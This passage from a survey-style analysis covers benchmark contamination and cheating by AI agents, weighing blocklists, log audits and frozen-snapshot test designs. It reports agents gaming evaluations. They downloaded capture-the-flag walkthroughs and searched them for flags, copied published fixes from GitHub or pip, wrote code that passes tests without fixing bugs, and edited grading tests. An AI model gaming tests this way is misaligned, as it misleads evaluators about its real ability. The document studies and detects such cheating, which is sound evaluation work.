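In addition to using the blocklist, Anthropic had another model review every transcript, checked the flagged ones by hand and marked confirmed cases as wrong. Eleven days after its first corrections to the document, it lowered the HLE score from 53.1% to 53.0% because a better detector had found three more cases. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can build cheap tools for large workloads, also used an AI judge to audit all 60 runs in case its blocklist was incomplete.

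In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) tested a blocklist with five openly available models on BrowseComp, where the tester can't just turn search off. They blocked Hugging Face dataset pages, GitHub repositories and any address that contained a benchmark's name, and applied the same rules to search queries and results. They counted a run as leaked only if it had a suspicious address or query and a language model judged that the returned text closely matched the question.

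| Agent | Runs with leakage | Accuracy on those runs, before and after blocking | Overall score, before and after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 63.4% → 58.3% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 65.9% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 70.2% → 69.6% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 64.2% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 71.3% → 70.8% |

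Agents-A1 lost 45 points on 11.2% of its runs, which accounts for the 5.1 points it lost overall. Apodex-mini had more leaked runs than DeepSeek-V4-Flash but lost much less, because it could solve most of the affected questions anyway. In one leaked run, the model needed the years an author had worked as a probation officer, and it found them in independent sources before a search returned them in a dataset record. A tester who counted every leaked run as a copied answer would have wrongly penalized the model.

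The drop for Agents-A1 is several times as large as the estimate for HLE and would matter in a ranking. It should be read with some caution, though, because Pang and colleagues were evaluating rivals of their own agent, Glasseeker-9B, which scored 61.6%. All five rivals scored higher than Glasseeker-9B before the blocking, and Agents-A1 scored lower afterwards. The defenses also restricted access to local files, so the web may not explain the whole drop, and blocking all GitHub repositories could have removed some legitimate sources along with the copies.

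Anthropic re-ran 11 flagged BrowseComp problems after updating its blocklist. A group of Opus 4.6 agents still solved 8 of them, and the correction lowered the group's score from 86.81% to 86.57%. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model still solved 5 of 11 problems, and the same correction lowered its score from 82.62% to 82.07%.

### Leaked answers in medical tests

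A suspicious address doesn't show that the agent saw an answer. For this reason, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, separated three types of leakage and built a detector for each:

- Benchmark metadata leakage means that a search returned an address that seems to belong to a test or to exam material. A program compares addresses with a list of patterns, some of them as general as "test" or "question".
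- Question-context leakage means that the agent retrieved the question's wording or source passage without the answer. A program finds the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share, and divides its length by the length of the question.
- Explicit answer leakage means that the agent retrieved the question together with its correct answer. A language model judges this, under instructions to reject similar questions that differ in details such as the patient's age.

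The team compared the output of the judge that detects explicit answers with human labels. On 160 questions from one test, the judge found 83% of the leaks with no false positives. On another test, about 95% of the leaks it reported were real.

Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. They chose medicine because exam-preparation sites, flashcard collections and forums reproduce many medical test questions. MedMCQA, drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, leaked by far the most. The agent retrieved explicit answers to 507 of its 2,089 questions, or about a quarter.

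| Test | Questions | Explicit answer retrieved | Accuracy before and after retrieving it | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 19% → 79% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 7.7% | 18% → 82% | 2.2 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 0% → 80% | 2.2 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 8% → 90% | 4.2 |
| HLE (biology and chemistry) | 149 | 2.0% | 20% → 100% | 8.9 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 8% → 48% | 2.5 |

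These data also give a leak rate per step to compare with the invented 0.05% per retrieval in the previous section's table. Explicit answers appeared in 0.1% of the agent's turns on MedXpertQA and 2.3% on MedMCQA. At 2.3% per turn and about 16 turns per question, the formula for independent retrievals predicts that 31% of MedMCQA questions would leak. The actual figure was lower, at 24%, probably because leaks cluster on certain questions.

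The before-and-after figures compare the agent's answer on the turn it found the leak with its answer on the next turn. They exaggerate the effect because the team counted a turn without an answer as wrong. An agent in the middle of a search often hasn't answered yet, so the "before" figure partly measures how often the agent was still undecided. The figures can also understate the effect, because some websites list the answer options in a different order, which misled the agent for a turn or two before it corrected itself.

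The hazard ratios measure how quickly agents reach the correct answer. At each turn, an agent that hasn't yet given the correct answer has some chance of giving it, and the hazard ratio is how many times larger that chance is once the agent has retrieved the explicit answer. The ratio was 2.3 on MedMCQA. On HLE it was 8.9, but that figure is based on three questions and has a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 32.

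Merely seeing a suspicious address had no such benefit. Its hazard ratio was below 1 on five of the six tests, so agents that had seen one were usually slower to reach the correct answer. Agents may have searched longer on hard questions and so come across more addresses of every kind, which is more likely than the addresses themselves slowing them down. The same effect could distort the hazard ratios for explicit answers.

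### The claim of up to 4% inflation

Wang and colleagues conclude that leakage inflated scores by up to 4% on the HLE questions. This matches the 4.05-point difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.83%) and its score on the 77 that produced no suspicious address (20.78%).

But the agent retrieved explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, so without them it would have lost at most 2 points. Finding a question's wording without its answer can't explain the other 2 points, because the agent failed all three questions where that happened. Those points would have to come from seeing suspicious addresses in a list of search results.

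More likely, the questions that produced such addresses were easier for this agent, or it got lucky. It correctly answered 16 of the 77 questions without a suspicious address and 21 of the 72 with one, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The same subtraction gives −2.9 points on MedMCQA and −1.5 on MedQA, which would mean that leakage lowered the scores. The GPQA results showed the same weakness in comparisons between groups of questions, and Wang and colleagues didn't re-run the leaked questions with the sources blocked.

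Leakage could still have added about 4 points to the agent's score on MedMCQA. The agent answered about 95% of the leaked questions correctly and 85% of the others. If the leaked questions were no harder than the rest, the leaks added about 10 points on a quarter of the test, or 2.5 points overall. If the agent would have scored only 72.5% on them without the leaks, which was its average on the whole test without web search, the leaks added about 5.4 points overall. Both estimates depend on a guess about how hard the leaked questions were, which a second run could measure.

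A high leak rate can also have almost no effect on scores. Wang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Deep Research the first 100 MedQA questions and found that for 60 of them, it visited pages containing both the question and its answer. It scored 97% without search, so copying could have raised its score by at most 3 points. With search, it scored 99%.

### Restricting the search moves the leak

If the open web holds too many copies, a tester could give the agent a smaller, better-chosen collection to search. Valyu Deep Research, a commercial agent, appears to work this way, drawing on curated sources such as the medical literature database PubMed. Wang and colleagues found no leaks when it answered the same 100 MedQA questions. It evidently didn't search exam-preparation sites or forums.

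Valyu leaked on 78% of the sampled questions from PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in PubMed. The paper's appendix gives 65 out of 100 for what seems to be the same test and doesn't explain the difference. The safety of a restricted search depends on how much its collection overlaps with the test's source material, so a collection that is clean for one test may contain most of the answers to another.

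Some of these PubMedQA cases may not be leaks. In the test's usual form, the model receives the article's abstract and has to interpret the results. An agent that finds the abstract by searching has found something the designer meant it to have. As with the lighthouse historian's article, whether that is a shortcut depends on what the tester wanted to measure.

Blocking sources also doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Pang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the BrowseComp questions with no access to the web or local files, and it answered up to 28% of them, compared with an average of 1.5% for smaller open models. They attribute this to GPT-5.5's broad knowledge, but the experiment doesn't distinguish broad knowledge from memorized test answers. An agent built on such a model can guess first and use the web only to check its guess. Even if a blocklist removed every copied answer from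 the agent's score, the tester would still be unsure how well it searches.

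## What audits of agent logs find

Testers can block a source to measure how much it raised a score, but only if they already know about the source. A log audit can uncover routes that nobody thought to block. Logs are too long for people to read in bulk, so auditors usually have language models search them for suspicious steps, then check the flagged steps by hand.

### How the reviewing models work

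CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the tool the center ran on its own stored logs. Three language models review each log. They receive a record of everything the agent did, the original grader's score, and the intended solution. They also receive a list of known ways to cheat on that test, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and a category for anything else. For each suspected case, a reviewer gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a reason, and the numbers of the messages a person should check. CAISI averages the confidence scores and reports cases that average at least 5.

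The reviewers need the intended solution because an honest but unusual solution can look like a shortcut. In a capture-the-flag test, for example, the agent has to break into a vulnerable system, or examine files from one, to find a secret string called a flag. Designers hide flags in many odd places, and the reviewers kept raising false alarms until CAISI gave them the official write-ups. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with overzealous reviewers, such as ones that report every internet search, because people can discard false alarms but never see the cases that reviewers miss. When the three reviewers disagreed, CAISI took it as a sign that a rule was unclear and rewrote the rule.

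### Walkthroughs and newer code

Cybench is a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past hacking competitions, and competitors often post walkthroughs afterward. CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a challenge with the help of a walkthrough, and one in which its predecessor o3 did. In one log, GPT-5 downloaded walkthroughs from the command line and searched them for "HTB", the letters that mark that challenge's flags. The search returned the flag, and GPT-5 submitted it on its next turn.

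The audit covered 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per model, and found two successes that relied on newer code, both by o3. o3 either opened the latest code on GitHub or downloaded the newest release with pip, a standard tool for installing Python software, and read the fix there.

CAISI had left the internet open so that agents could install the software their tasks required. The pip case shows how hard it is to allow this while blocking the exploit, since the agent used a command the tester had wanted it to have. To block the exploit without removing pip, the tester would have to control which versions pip can fetch.

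The same audit also found exploits that didn't need the web:

| What the agent did | Test | Needs the web | Successful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a walkthrough or flag online | Cybench | Yes | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 |
| Read a newer version of the code | SWE-bench Verified | Yes | o3: 2 |
| Looked at later changes in the stored version history | SWE-bench Verified | No | None (Opus 4 saw later changes, but not the fix) |
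| Wrote code that passes the tests without properly fixing the bug | SWE-bench Verified | No | o4-mini: 5 |
| Affected the target server without using the specified flaw | CVE-Bench | No | At least five models, on several of 15 tasks |
| Guessed the flag | Cybench | No | None |
| Edited the tests | SWE-bench Verified | No | None |

Web lookup was therefore a minor part of the successful cheating that CAISI found in these 2025 models. More of the cheating exploited weak graders, as in the BenchShield collection.

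All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess succeeded. Some agents edited the tests that would grade them, which had no effect because the grader restores the original tests before scoring. The number of successful exploits therefore depends partly on how well designers secured the benchmark beforehand. Cybench's designers made flags too hard to guess, but they could not control the walkthroughs published online.

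After the audit, CAISI took its coding tests offline. Its cybersecurity tests still let agents install packages and visit a list of approved sites, because the logs showed agents using the web legitimately, for example to read documentation or look up factored numbers in a public database. Agents could still exploit pip in those tests, but that probably matters less when the answer is a flag published in a blog post.

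The center also found that its written rules had been poor. It had never told agents not to look up Cybench walkthroughs, so GPT-5 had broken no stated rule. Its CVE-Bench rule was too broad. It banned looking up any further information about the flaw, although the center thought downloading the affected program's source code was reasonable. The new rule allows agents to download the source code but bans published analyses and attack code. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms from the reviewing models.

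From logs that other evaluators had posted, CAISI learned that those evaluators had been running SWE-bench Verified without internet access. CAISI had found no clear statement of the preferred setting in the benchmark's documentation. Two laboratories could therefore publish scores for the same test without knowing that only one of them had given its agents access to the published fixes.

### Eight lookups on a public leaderboard

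In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. They analyzed 2,184 logs from four of the benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to search logs for behavior the user describes.

Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent came across the official answer to its task. All eight occurred on AssistantBench, a test of multi-step web errands, and the agents found the answers on Hugging Face or in arXiv papers. The researchers had used the public version of the test, whose answers are online.

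The eight cases are those in which an agent was exposed to an answer, whether or not it used it. In two of the three cases described, the agent didn't use what it had found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came across its task's result in the benchmark's dataset and carried on without it. GPT-4.1 found an answer in a summary of a paper and decided to solve the task itself. In the third case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the answer and remarked that the dataset was for testing AI agents.

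The eight cases are also hard to turn into a rate. They make up 0.5% of 1,634 logs, a total that excludes one benchmark for a reason explained below. AssistantBench supplied only some of those logs, so the rate on AssistantBench must have been higher. The log analysis didn't include GAIA and Online Mind2Web, two other benchmarks on the leaderboard that also send agents onto the web. The team checked samples of Docent's flags by hand and found that 87–100% were right, but those samples were for other behaviors, such as breaking instructions. The checks also can't show how many cases Docent missed.

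The worst leak in the project came from an agent supplied with TAU-bench, a customer-service test. The agent gave its model a file of worked examples before each task, and analysis with Docent showed that the file contained questions from the test itself. The leak involved neither the web nor any agent's choices. Kapoor and colleagues had by then spent about $1,000 on runs with that agent, and they threw out all of its results. The same log analysis found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card.

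### Newer models look up more fixes

The CAISI and leaderboard audits cover models released by 2025. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of cheating in its own capture-the-flag tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. These rates combine web searches for answers with other behavior, such as probing the test software, so the rate for web searches alone can't be higher and is probably lower.

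AISI manually reviews the logs for every capability result it publishes, and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated those results. As in the CAISI audit, the number of cheating attempts is weak evidence of whether cheating inflated the final scores.

A much higher figure comes from Cursor, which sells a coding agent. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an auditing agent read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at maximum effort. The auditor saw the task and the log, but not whether the run had passed. It judged that the model had found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word in 57% of the runs, and had taken the fix from the stored version history in another 9%. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix in one of these ways.

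Cursor then closed both routes by deleting the version history before each run and blocking all network traffic except downloads from approved software registries. Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

That drop is much smaller than one would expect from the audit alone. If 63% of the successes used a retrieved fix, those runs contributed about 55 of the 87.1 points. If the model had been unable to solve any of those tasks itself, its score would have fallen by all 55 points when the routes were sealed, but it fell by 14. Assuming its other successes stayed the same, it could still solve roughly three quarters of the tasks for which it had looked up the fix. It may have remembered some of those fixes from training, or found them in the software registries that Cursor left open. Either way, finding copying in most successful runs doesn't show that most of the score is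 false.

Results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test covering several programming languages, suggest that the problem has grown quickly within one family of models:

| Model (effort setting) | Score with the usual access | Score with both routes sealed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
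| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |

Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, beats Opus 4.6 with the usual access but loses to it when both routes are blocked. These drops are large enough to change a ranking, unlike the leaks on Humanity's Last Exam.

The exact numbers warrant caution. Jain reports no error rate for the auditing agent. Sealing the network also removes legitimate help such as documentation. Cursor used old copies of the test environments, from before the benchmark's maintainers removed later changes from the version history. Attempts also became more frequent when the prompt included an instruction to keep working without stopping. Cursor promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative, which gives it a reason to criticize public ones. But it also reports a result that reflects badly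 on its own model, which had the largest drop of any on SWE-bench Pro, at 20.7 points.

The two 2026 studies seem to disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute found no clear link and attributed the differences largely to how developers train each model. Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models cheat far more, but the table shows this only for the Claude models. The drop hardly differs between the two GPT models. Training differences between companies would explain both results better than capability would.

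### When a retrieved answer counts

Terminal-Bench lets agents use the open internet and publishes its tasks and solutions. Its *Leaderboard integrity update* says the usual loophole is an agent finding a solution online. The maintainers now require a full log for every passing run, have an agent review every log, and score any run that used a solution from the internet as zero.

Terminal-Bench treats cheating by the people who submit an agent as a separate offense and removes the whole submission. One company had hidden encrypted solutions inside its agent's program, where a reviewer looking for web requests would not find them. A case that was harder to classify involved ForgeCode, an agent that writes itself a file of notes before starting. In several runs, it had downloaded the solution into those notes. Terminal-Bench lists this under cheating by submitters but applied the milder penalty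 of scoring the affected runs zero.

Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes comparisons of AI models, adopted the same rule in August 2026. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* includes the full instructions for its reviewing agent. Under those instructions, an agent scores zero if it obtains a task's reference solution from outside, whether by using a search engine, copying a code repository or downloading a dataset. It scores zero even if it rewrote the solution in its own words or also did real work. Agents may install packages and read documentation. They may also search for the solution, provided they don't find it and then work out the answer themselves.

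The rule also covers an agent that submits a correct value it never computed. It would probably apply to the model that reported an exact token count for a dataset it couldn't download.

In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied these instructions to two openly available models, K2-Horizon and Qwen3.6, on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Their reviewing agent flagged 17 of 2,300 passing runs, or 0.7%. Thirteen of the 17 exploited something inside the environment. In three, for instance, the agent restored a repaired file from the version history, and in another three it made a program exit before it would have crashed.

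Only four runs fetched an answer from outside. Three of these were on the same task, repairing the compiler for the programming language OCaml, where the agent downloaded the official source code and copied its one-line fix. Jain found the same exploit in more than half of the SWE-bench Pro runs. Here it occurred on a task built around a bug that somebody had already fixed in public, so the low overall rate may reflect the mix of tasks on Terminal-Bench as much as the models.

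The fourth case arose from how Bhandari and colleagues ran their agents. At each turn, one model proposed several actions and a second picked the one most likely to make progress. On an ambiguous task about text retrieval, the second model picked an attempt to reach the benchmark's public repository, on the grounds that the repository's code probably defined the expected answer. It kept picking such steps until the agent had read the reference solution. This happened in one of the 1,870 passing runs that used a selecting model, so it isn't evidence of a general tendency, but it shows how choosing actions only for apparent progress can lead an agent to an exploit.

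### Whether a better test would make logs unnecessary

Kirgis and colleagues argue that no evaluation of an agent is credible without log analysis. One objection they answer is that a well-built test would leave nothing for an audit to find. They accept this in theory but reply that testers can't foresee every shortcut in long, open-ended tasks. The audits support this reply, since experienced evaluators left the internet open for package installation.

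If a test can run offline, a tester can rule out web lookup by cutting the network connection, without reading any logs, although she would still miss local leaks like the one in TAU-bench. Testers can also detect cheating from scores alone. NIST describes a project in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic rewrote common tests so that no honest solution existed and any passing run must have cheated. Some leading models cheated in most cases. This method measures a model's tendency to cheat, but it doesn't show which passes on the original test were honest.

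Kirgis and colleagues reject another objection, that an agent succeeds whenever it gets the right result, even by an unexpected route. They argue that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will do elsewhere. An agent that depends on published fixes won't help with a bug nobody has solved yet, and its score doesn't show how often it would fail for this reason.

The third objection is that reviewing models also make mistakes, so someone has to check their work. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting one kind of behavior in a finished log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and costs less than running more tests. They recommend that people label a separate set of logs to measure the reviewer's errors.

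They also show that logs can reveal scores that are too low. They found faults in 25 of TAU-bench's 50 airline tasks, such as reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy. After they removed those tasks, the share of tasks that a model solved five times out of five, averaged over 13 models, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Part of that rise was inevitable, because they had started their search for faults with tasks that almost every agent failed.

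### What reviewers miss and what they count

Nobody knows how many cases these audits missed. Counting them would require reading many unflagged logs, and the logs are so long and complex that Kapoor and colleagues measured only how accurate the flags were. CAISI warns that its figures reflect what its current tool detects and aren't a firm statement about any model. An audit can therefore establish a minimum number of web lookups, but finding none is weak evidence that none happened.

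Rates from different audits are also hard to compare. CAISI used old logs from other projects, and the number of attempts at each Cybench task varied between models. Its count of three cases for GPT-5 and one for o3 therefore doesn't show which model cheats more often. Artificial Analysis divides the flagged passing runs by all attempts, including failures. By that measure, the 17 cases on Terminal-Bench would be 0.5% of 3,560 attempts instead of 0.7% of 2,300 passing runs.

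Definitions of cheating differ more than the arithmetic used to measure it. The British institute's definition, quoted by CyberScoop, covers any attempt to take an unintended shortcut by acting outside the task's scope or against its rules. An agent that searches for a walkthrough, finds nothing and then solves the challenge honestly could count as cheating in that study, while Artificial Analysis would give it full credit. Both choices make sense, because the first is for a study of how models behave and the second is for a leaderboard. Kirgis and colleagues recommend separately reporting how often the behavior occurs in passing and failing runs, which would let readers calculate both measures.

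Logs also don't establish what the agent was trying to do. According to a CyberScoop caption, all the models in the British study showed some deception, but The Decoder reports the institute's view that "cheating" doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive. In one of the SWE-bench logs, o3 wrote that it would download the published change from GitHub for "a lesson", which could mean either studying the change or copying it.

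Jain describes a case from SWE-bench Multilingual in which an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq. The copy of jq on the test machine was newer than the bug, so the bug did not appear when the agent ran it. The agent concluded that somebody had already fixed it and went looking for the fix, as a programmer at work might well have done.

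## Frozen snapshots and the live web compared as test designs

Log audits catch leaks after an agent has run, but a tester can also decide beforehand what the agent can reach. The lighthouse designer could send her agent to the live web, give it a few thousand stored pages to search, or build copies of whole websites on her own machines. Stored pages and self-hosted copies are both frozen snapshots, so every run starts from the same material. Freezing restores the three conditions that allow hardening to finish, but it also changes what the test measures. Live tests, in turn, have problems besides cheating by the agent.

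### Fixed document collections

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a frozen version of BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 obscure questions with answers but no sources. The team gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. o3 produced nothing usable for 124 questions, and the team dropped another 137 because it couldn't download all the pages o3 had cited. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 and filling gaps in the evidence, and 830 questions passed.

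A collection containing only evidence would have made the search too easy, so the team added distractors. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, and the team downloaded up to 100 Google results for each. The finished collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents and 76 distractors per original question.

A language model grades the agent's final answer against the stored answer. Because the team knows which documents hold the evidence, it can also tell failed searches from failed reasoning. GPT-4.1 answered 93% of the questions correctly when given all the evidence, but only 15% when it had to find the evidence with BM25, a standard search method that matches words.

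Freezing also keeps the answers correct. Chen and colleagues give the example of a question about how many publications an author has, where the evidence is a personal web page that lists seven. The copy in the frozen collection will still list seven, whatever the author publishes later.

When the documents are fixed, testers can change only the search tool and measure its effect, which can be large enough to reverse a ranking. With BM25, which matches words, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.0% and Claude Opus 4 scored 15.5%. With a tool that compares meanings, Opus 4 led by 36.1% to 28.7%. Live tests usually rely on a commercial search engine, which its owner can change without notice, so two laboratories that tested the same agents a month apart could rank them differently.

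The collection's main weakness is that Chen and colleagues built it around the questions. Roughly 5,000 of its documents, or one in twenty, are evidence for one of the questions, while such pages are extremely rare on the web. To check whether this matters, the researchers added educational web pages until the collection had 9.77 million documents. They describe this as about ten times the original size, but it's nearly a hundred times. With the meaning-based search tool, accuracy fell from 10.4% to 8.3% for one openly available agent and to 7.1% for another. The researchers conclude that the small collection is good enough to compare agents and search tools. But those two agents made fewer than two searches per question, so the result is weak evidence about agents that make twenty or more.

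A fixed collection also lets testers run a control with the labeled evidence removed, which isn't possible on the web because they can block only the copies they know about. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which studies whether agents search or merely verify what they already know, rebuilt the BrowseComp-Plus index without the documents labeled as evidence, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. An agent that still answers correctly must have known the answer, guessed it, or found it in a document that the annotators missed.

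### Copied and simulated websites

Documents are enough to test research, but many agents also have to click buttons, fill in forms and place orders. WebArena, released in 2023, let agents do this on self-hosted imitations of shopping, social media and productivity sites. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists WebArena as having 812 tasks, which programs check automatically. GPT-4 completed 14% of them, and people completed 78%.

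Sun, Shi and Chen (2025) instead built their benchmark, WebArxiv, by copying a real site, arXiv, where researchers post papers. A crawler follows links from the main category pages and saves each page's code, style sheets and scripts, along with a screenshot and a text outline. A fixed version of a browser then displays the saved pages offline. In the 510 tasks, agents look up the site's rules, find papers that meet several conditions, or compare the experiments in two papers. Answers must match the stored ones exactly. This gives every evaluator the same result, but Sun and colleagues found that it marks some correct paraphrases as wrong.

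The researchers generated 1,000 tasks and discarded 167 as expired. Tasks about finding papers had the heaviest losses, with 62 of 200 expired. People visit such a site largely to see what is new, so the remaining tasks are probably less typical of ordinary use than the discarded ones.

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) lets testers control how websites change. It includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions that mostly imitate web design from different periods. Some early versions have the search box at the bottom of the page, and a modern one has pop-up advertisements. The 231 tasks and the underlying data are the same in every version, so a change in score comes from the interface. Agents that work from screenshots coped badly with the changes, and agents that read the page's text became brittle after being trained on a single version. The facts on the pages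 stay the same, though, so this design covers only part of what changes on the web.

Yuan and colleagues automated site building with a system also called WebForge, in which language models plan a task, create a small website for it, and add pop-ups, cookie notices and slow loading. Another model then replays the planned solution in a browser, and the system rejects the task if the replay fails. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed. When a task requires the agent to do something rather than find a fact, the site computes a code from the agent's actions, which the agent must report. To make cheating harder, the sites encrypt stored data, disguise their program code and return decoy error codes.

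These measures make exploits harder to use but don't remove them all. A WebForge site is a set of files that a browser opens directly, so the code that checks the agent's work runs in the browser the agent controls. An agent that can only click and type probably can't interfere with that code, but one with a command line might. The replay also tests only the planned route, so a shorter one might work too.

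### How live tests age

WebVoyager tests agents on 643 tasks, such as finding a recipe or a hotel, on 15 real websites, including Amazon, GitHub and Google Flights. A person or a language model judges each result. For *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), Akkil, Allaham and colleagues had two people check every task. More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, many of them now in the past, so a task such as finding a room in Bali for January 2024 can no longer be completed. Other tasks involve finding businesses that are open now, so the correct answer depends on when and where the agent runs.

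Evaluators have to repair or drop such tasks, and each team does this differently. Skyvern, a company that makes a web agent, replaced a search for a five-star cookie recipe with an easier search for one with at least 4.5 stars. Another developer, Browser Use, dropped 55 tasks as impossible and reported a success rate of 89% on the remaining 588. Akkil and colleagues judged many of the 55 to be difficult but possible. If Browser Use's agent had attempted all 55 and failed every one, its score on the full set would have been about 81%. Some of the tasks really were impossible, so a fair score would lie between 81% and 89%. The aging of the test gave Browser Use room to raise its agent's score, though the agent itself did nothing wrong.

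Estimates of how quickly tasks expire vary. Yuan and colleagues cite two projects that examined tasks from Mind2Web, an earlier benchmark covering 137 websites. WebCanvas reported that 12% of its sample expired within a year, while Online-Mind2Web reported that nearly half the original tasks were outdated within two years. At a steady 12% a year, only about 23% would have expired after two years. The projects may have used different samples or definitions of expiry, so neither figure can be used as a general rate.

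WebVoyager also lets agents leave the website where they start. An agent that can't find a vegetarian lasagna on the intended recipe site can use a search engine to find one elsewhere. There is no way to tell whether this is an exploit, because the task doesn't specify whether the recipe must come from the intended site.

Akkil and colleagues rewrote the benchmark to fix these problems. Each of their 535 tasks names the required website, and an agent that finishes the job on another site fails. A script replaces fixed dates with relative ones, such as 20 days from today, so the calendar is equally hard to use in every run. People may solve CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors) for the agent and may restart a run after an outage, but not after the agent's own mistake. Two researchers graded each run against written criteria and agreed 95.9% of the time.

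On this version, OpenAI's agent Operator succeeded on 68.6% of tasks, while OpenAI had reported 87% on the original. It completed every task on Apple's website and 35% of those on Booking.com. Akkil and colleagues had removed tasks that didn't really require web navigation, which they put at about 15% of the original, but this can't explain much of the gap. If Operator had solved all of those tasks, its score on the rest would still have been about 85%. The replacement tasks are harder, the rules are stricter, and the websites had changed in the meantime, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was wrong for the test it ran. Most of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which develops its own web agents.

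Live runs made at the same time can still differ because of the agent's location. ESPN's home page shows different sports depending on the visitor's country, and European law makes many sites display cookie notices that American visitors don't see. Many published WebVoyager results don't include the agent's location.

### Grading without access to the site's records

A tester can't inspect a real shop's order database, so the grader on a live test has to judge from screenshots, the recorded steps and the agent's own account. Akkil and colleagues cite the Online-Mind2Web team's finding that automatic graders for WebVoyager disagreed with people in 20–40% of cases. Yuan and colleagues report that Browser Use scored about 90% on WebVoyager but 30% on Online-Mind2Web, which covers 136 websites and relies on careful human grading. The broader range of tasks could explain part of that drop, and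 lenient graders on WebVoyager may well explain some of it.

Correcting a grader in only one direction also distorts the score. Browser Use had people review the runs its automatic grader marked as failed or uncertain, but not those it passed. Suppose 60 of 100 runs really succeed and the grader is wrong about one run in five. It passes 48 of the successes and 8 of the failures. Reviewers restore the 12 successes it rejected, but nobody catches the 8 false passes, so the published score is 68% instead of 60%.

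A tester who owns the site can check what an agent did there. For *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) built six imitation sites, including a bookstore and a hotel search, that log every meaningful action. A program checks each run for the log entries that the task requires. One combination of model and software reported finishing all 152 tasks, so a grader that relied on the agent's final message would have passed every run, but only 59% had the required log entries.

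The logs record intermediate steps as well as the final state, so a task can require an action that leaves no trace at the end. But the task author can still forget a condition. An agent that ordered the right book and an unwanted one would probably pass unless the author had ruled out extra purchases.

### What freezing removes, keeps and loses

| Feature | On the live web | In a frozen snapshot |
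|---|---|---|
| **Removed** | | |
| Answers published after the test | Can appear between any two runs | Agents can't reach them |
| Outside people and services | Agents can contact or disrupt them | Out of reach, if the sandbox holds |
| Changes in search results | Differ by date, place and provider | The same for every run |
| **Kept** | | |
| Answers that were online at the time of the crawl | Remain until their publishers remove them | Remain until the tester deletes them |
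| Faulty graders | Hard to check against the site's records | Still possible, but easier to check |
| Answers the model learned in training | No network rule can block them | No network rule can block them |
| **Added** | | |
| Flaws in the copy | None | Missing pages, exposed files, unrealistic behavior |
| **Lost** | | |
| Changing facts and layouts | Every agent has to cope with them | Absent unless the tester simulates them |
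| Unfamiliar pages | Practically unlimited | Limited to the stored pages |
| Honest alternative routes | Many, including some the designer never considered | Only those that the stored pages happen to support |

Leaks in a frozen crawl are easier to fix than leaks on the live web, because a deleted page stays deleted. But the tester still has to find them, and any leak she misses will be in every run. Choosing good sources can also introduce leaks, as happened with Valyu on PubMedQA.

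A frozen snapshot can make an agent look worse than it is because it leaves out some routes to the answer. The evidence in BrowseComp-Plus comes from pages that o3 and the student annotators found. On the live web, an agent might reach the same answer through a digitized local newspaper that they never opened. In the frozen collection, its search for that newspaper fails, so the agent earns no points even though its research plan was sound.

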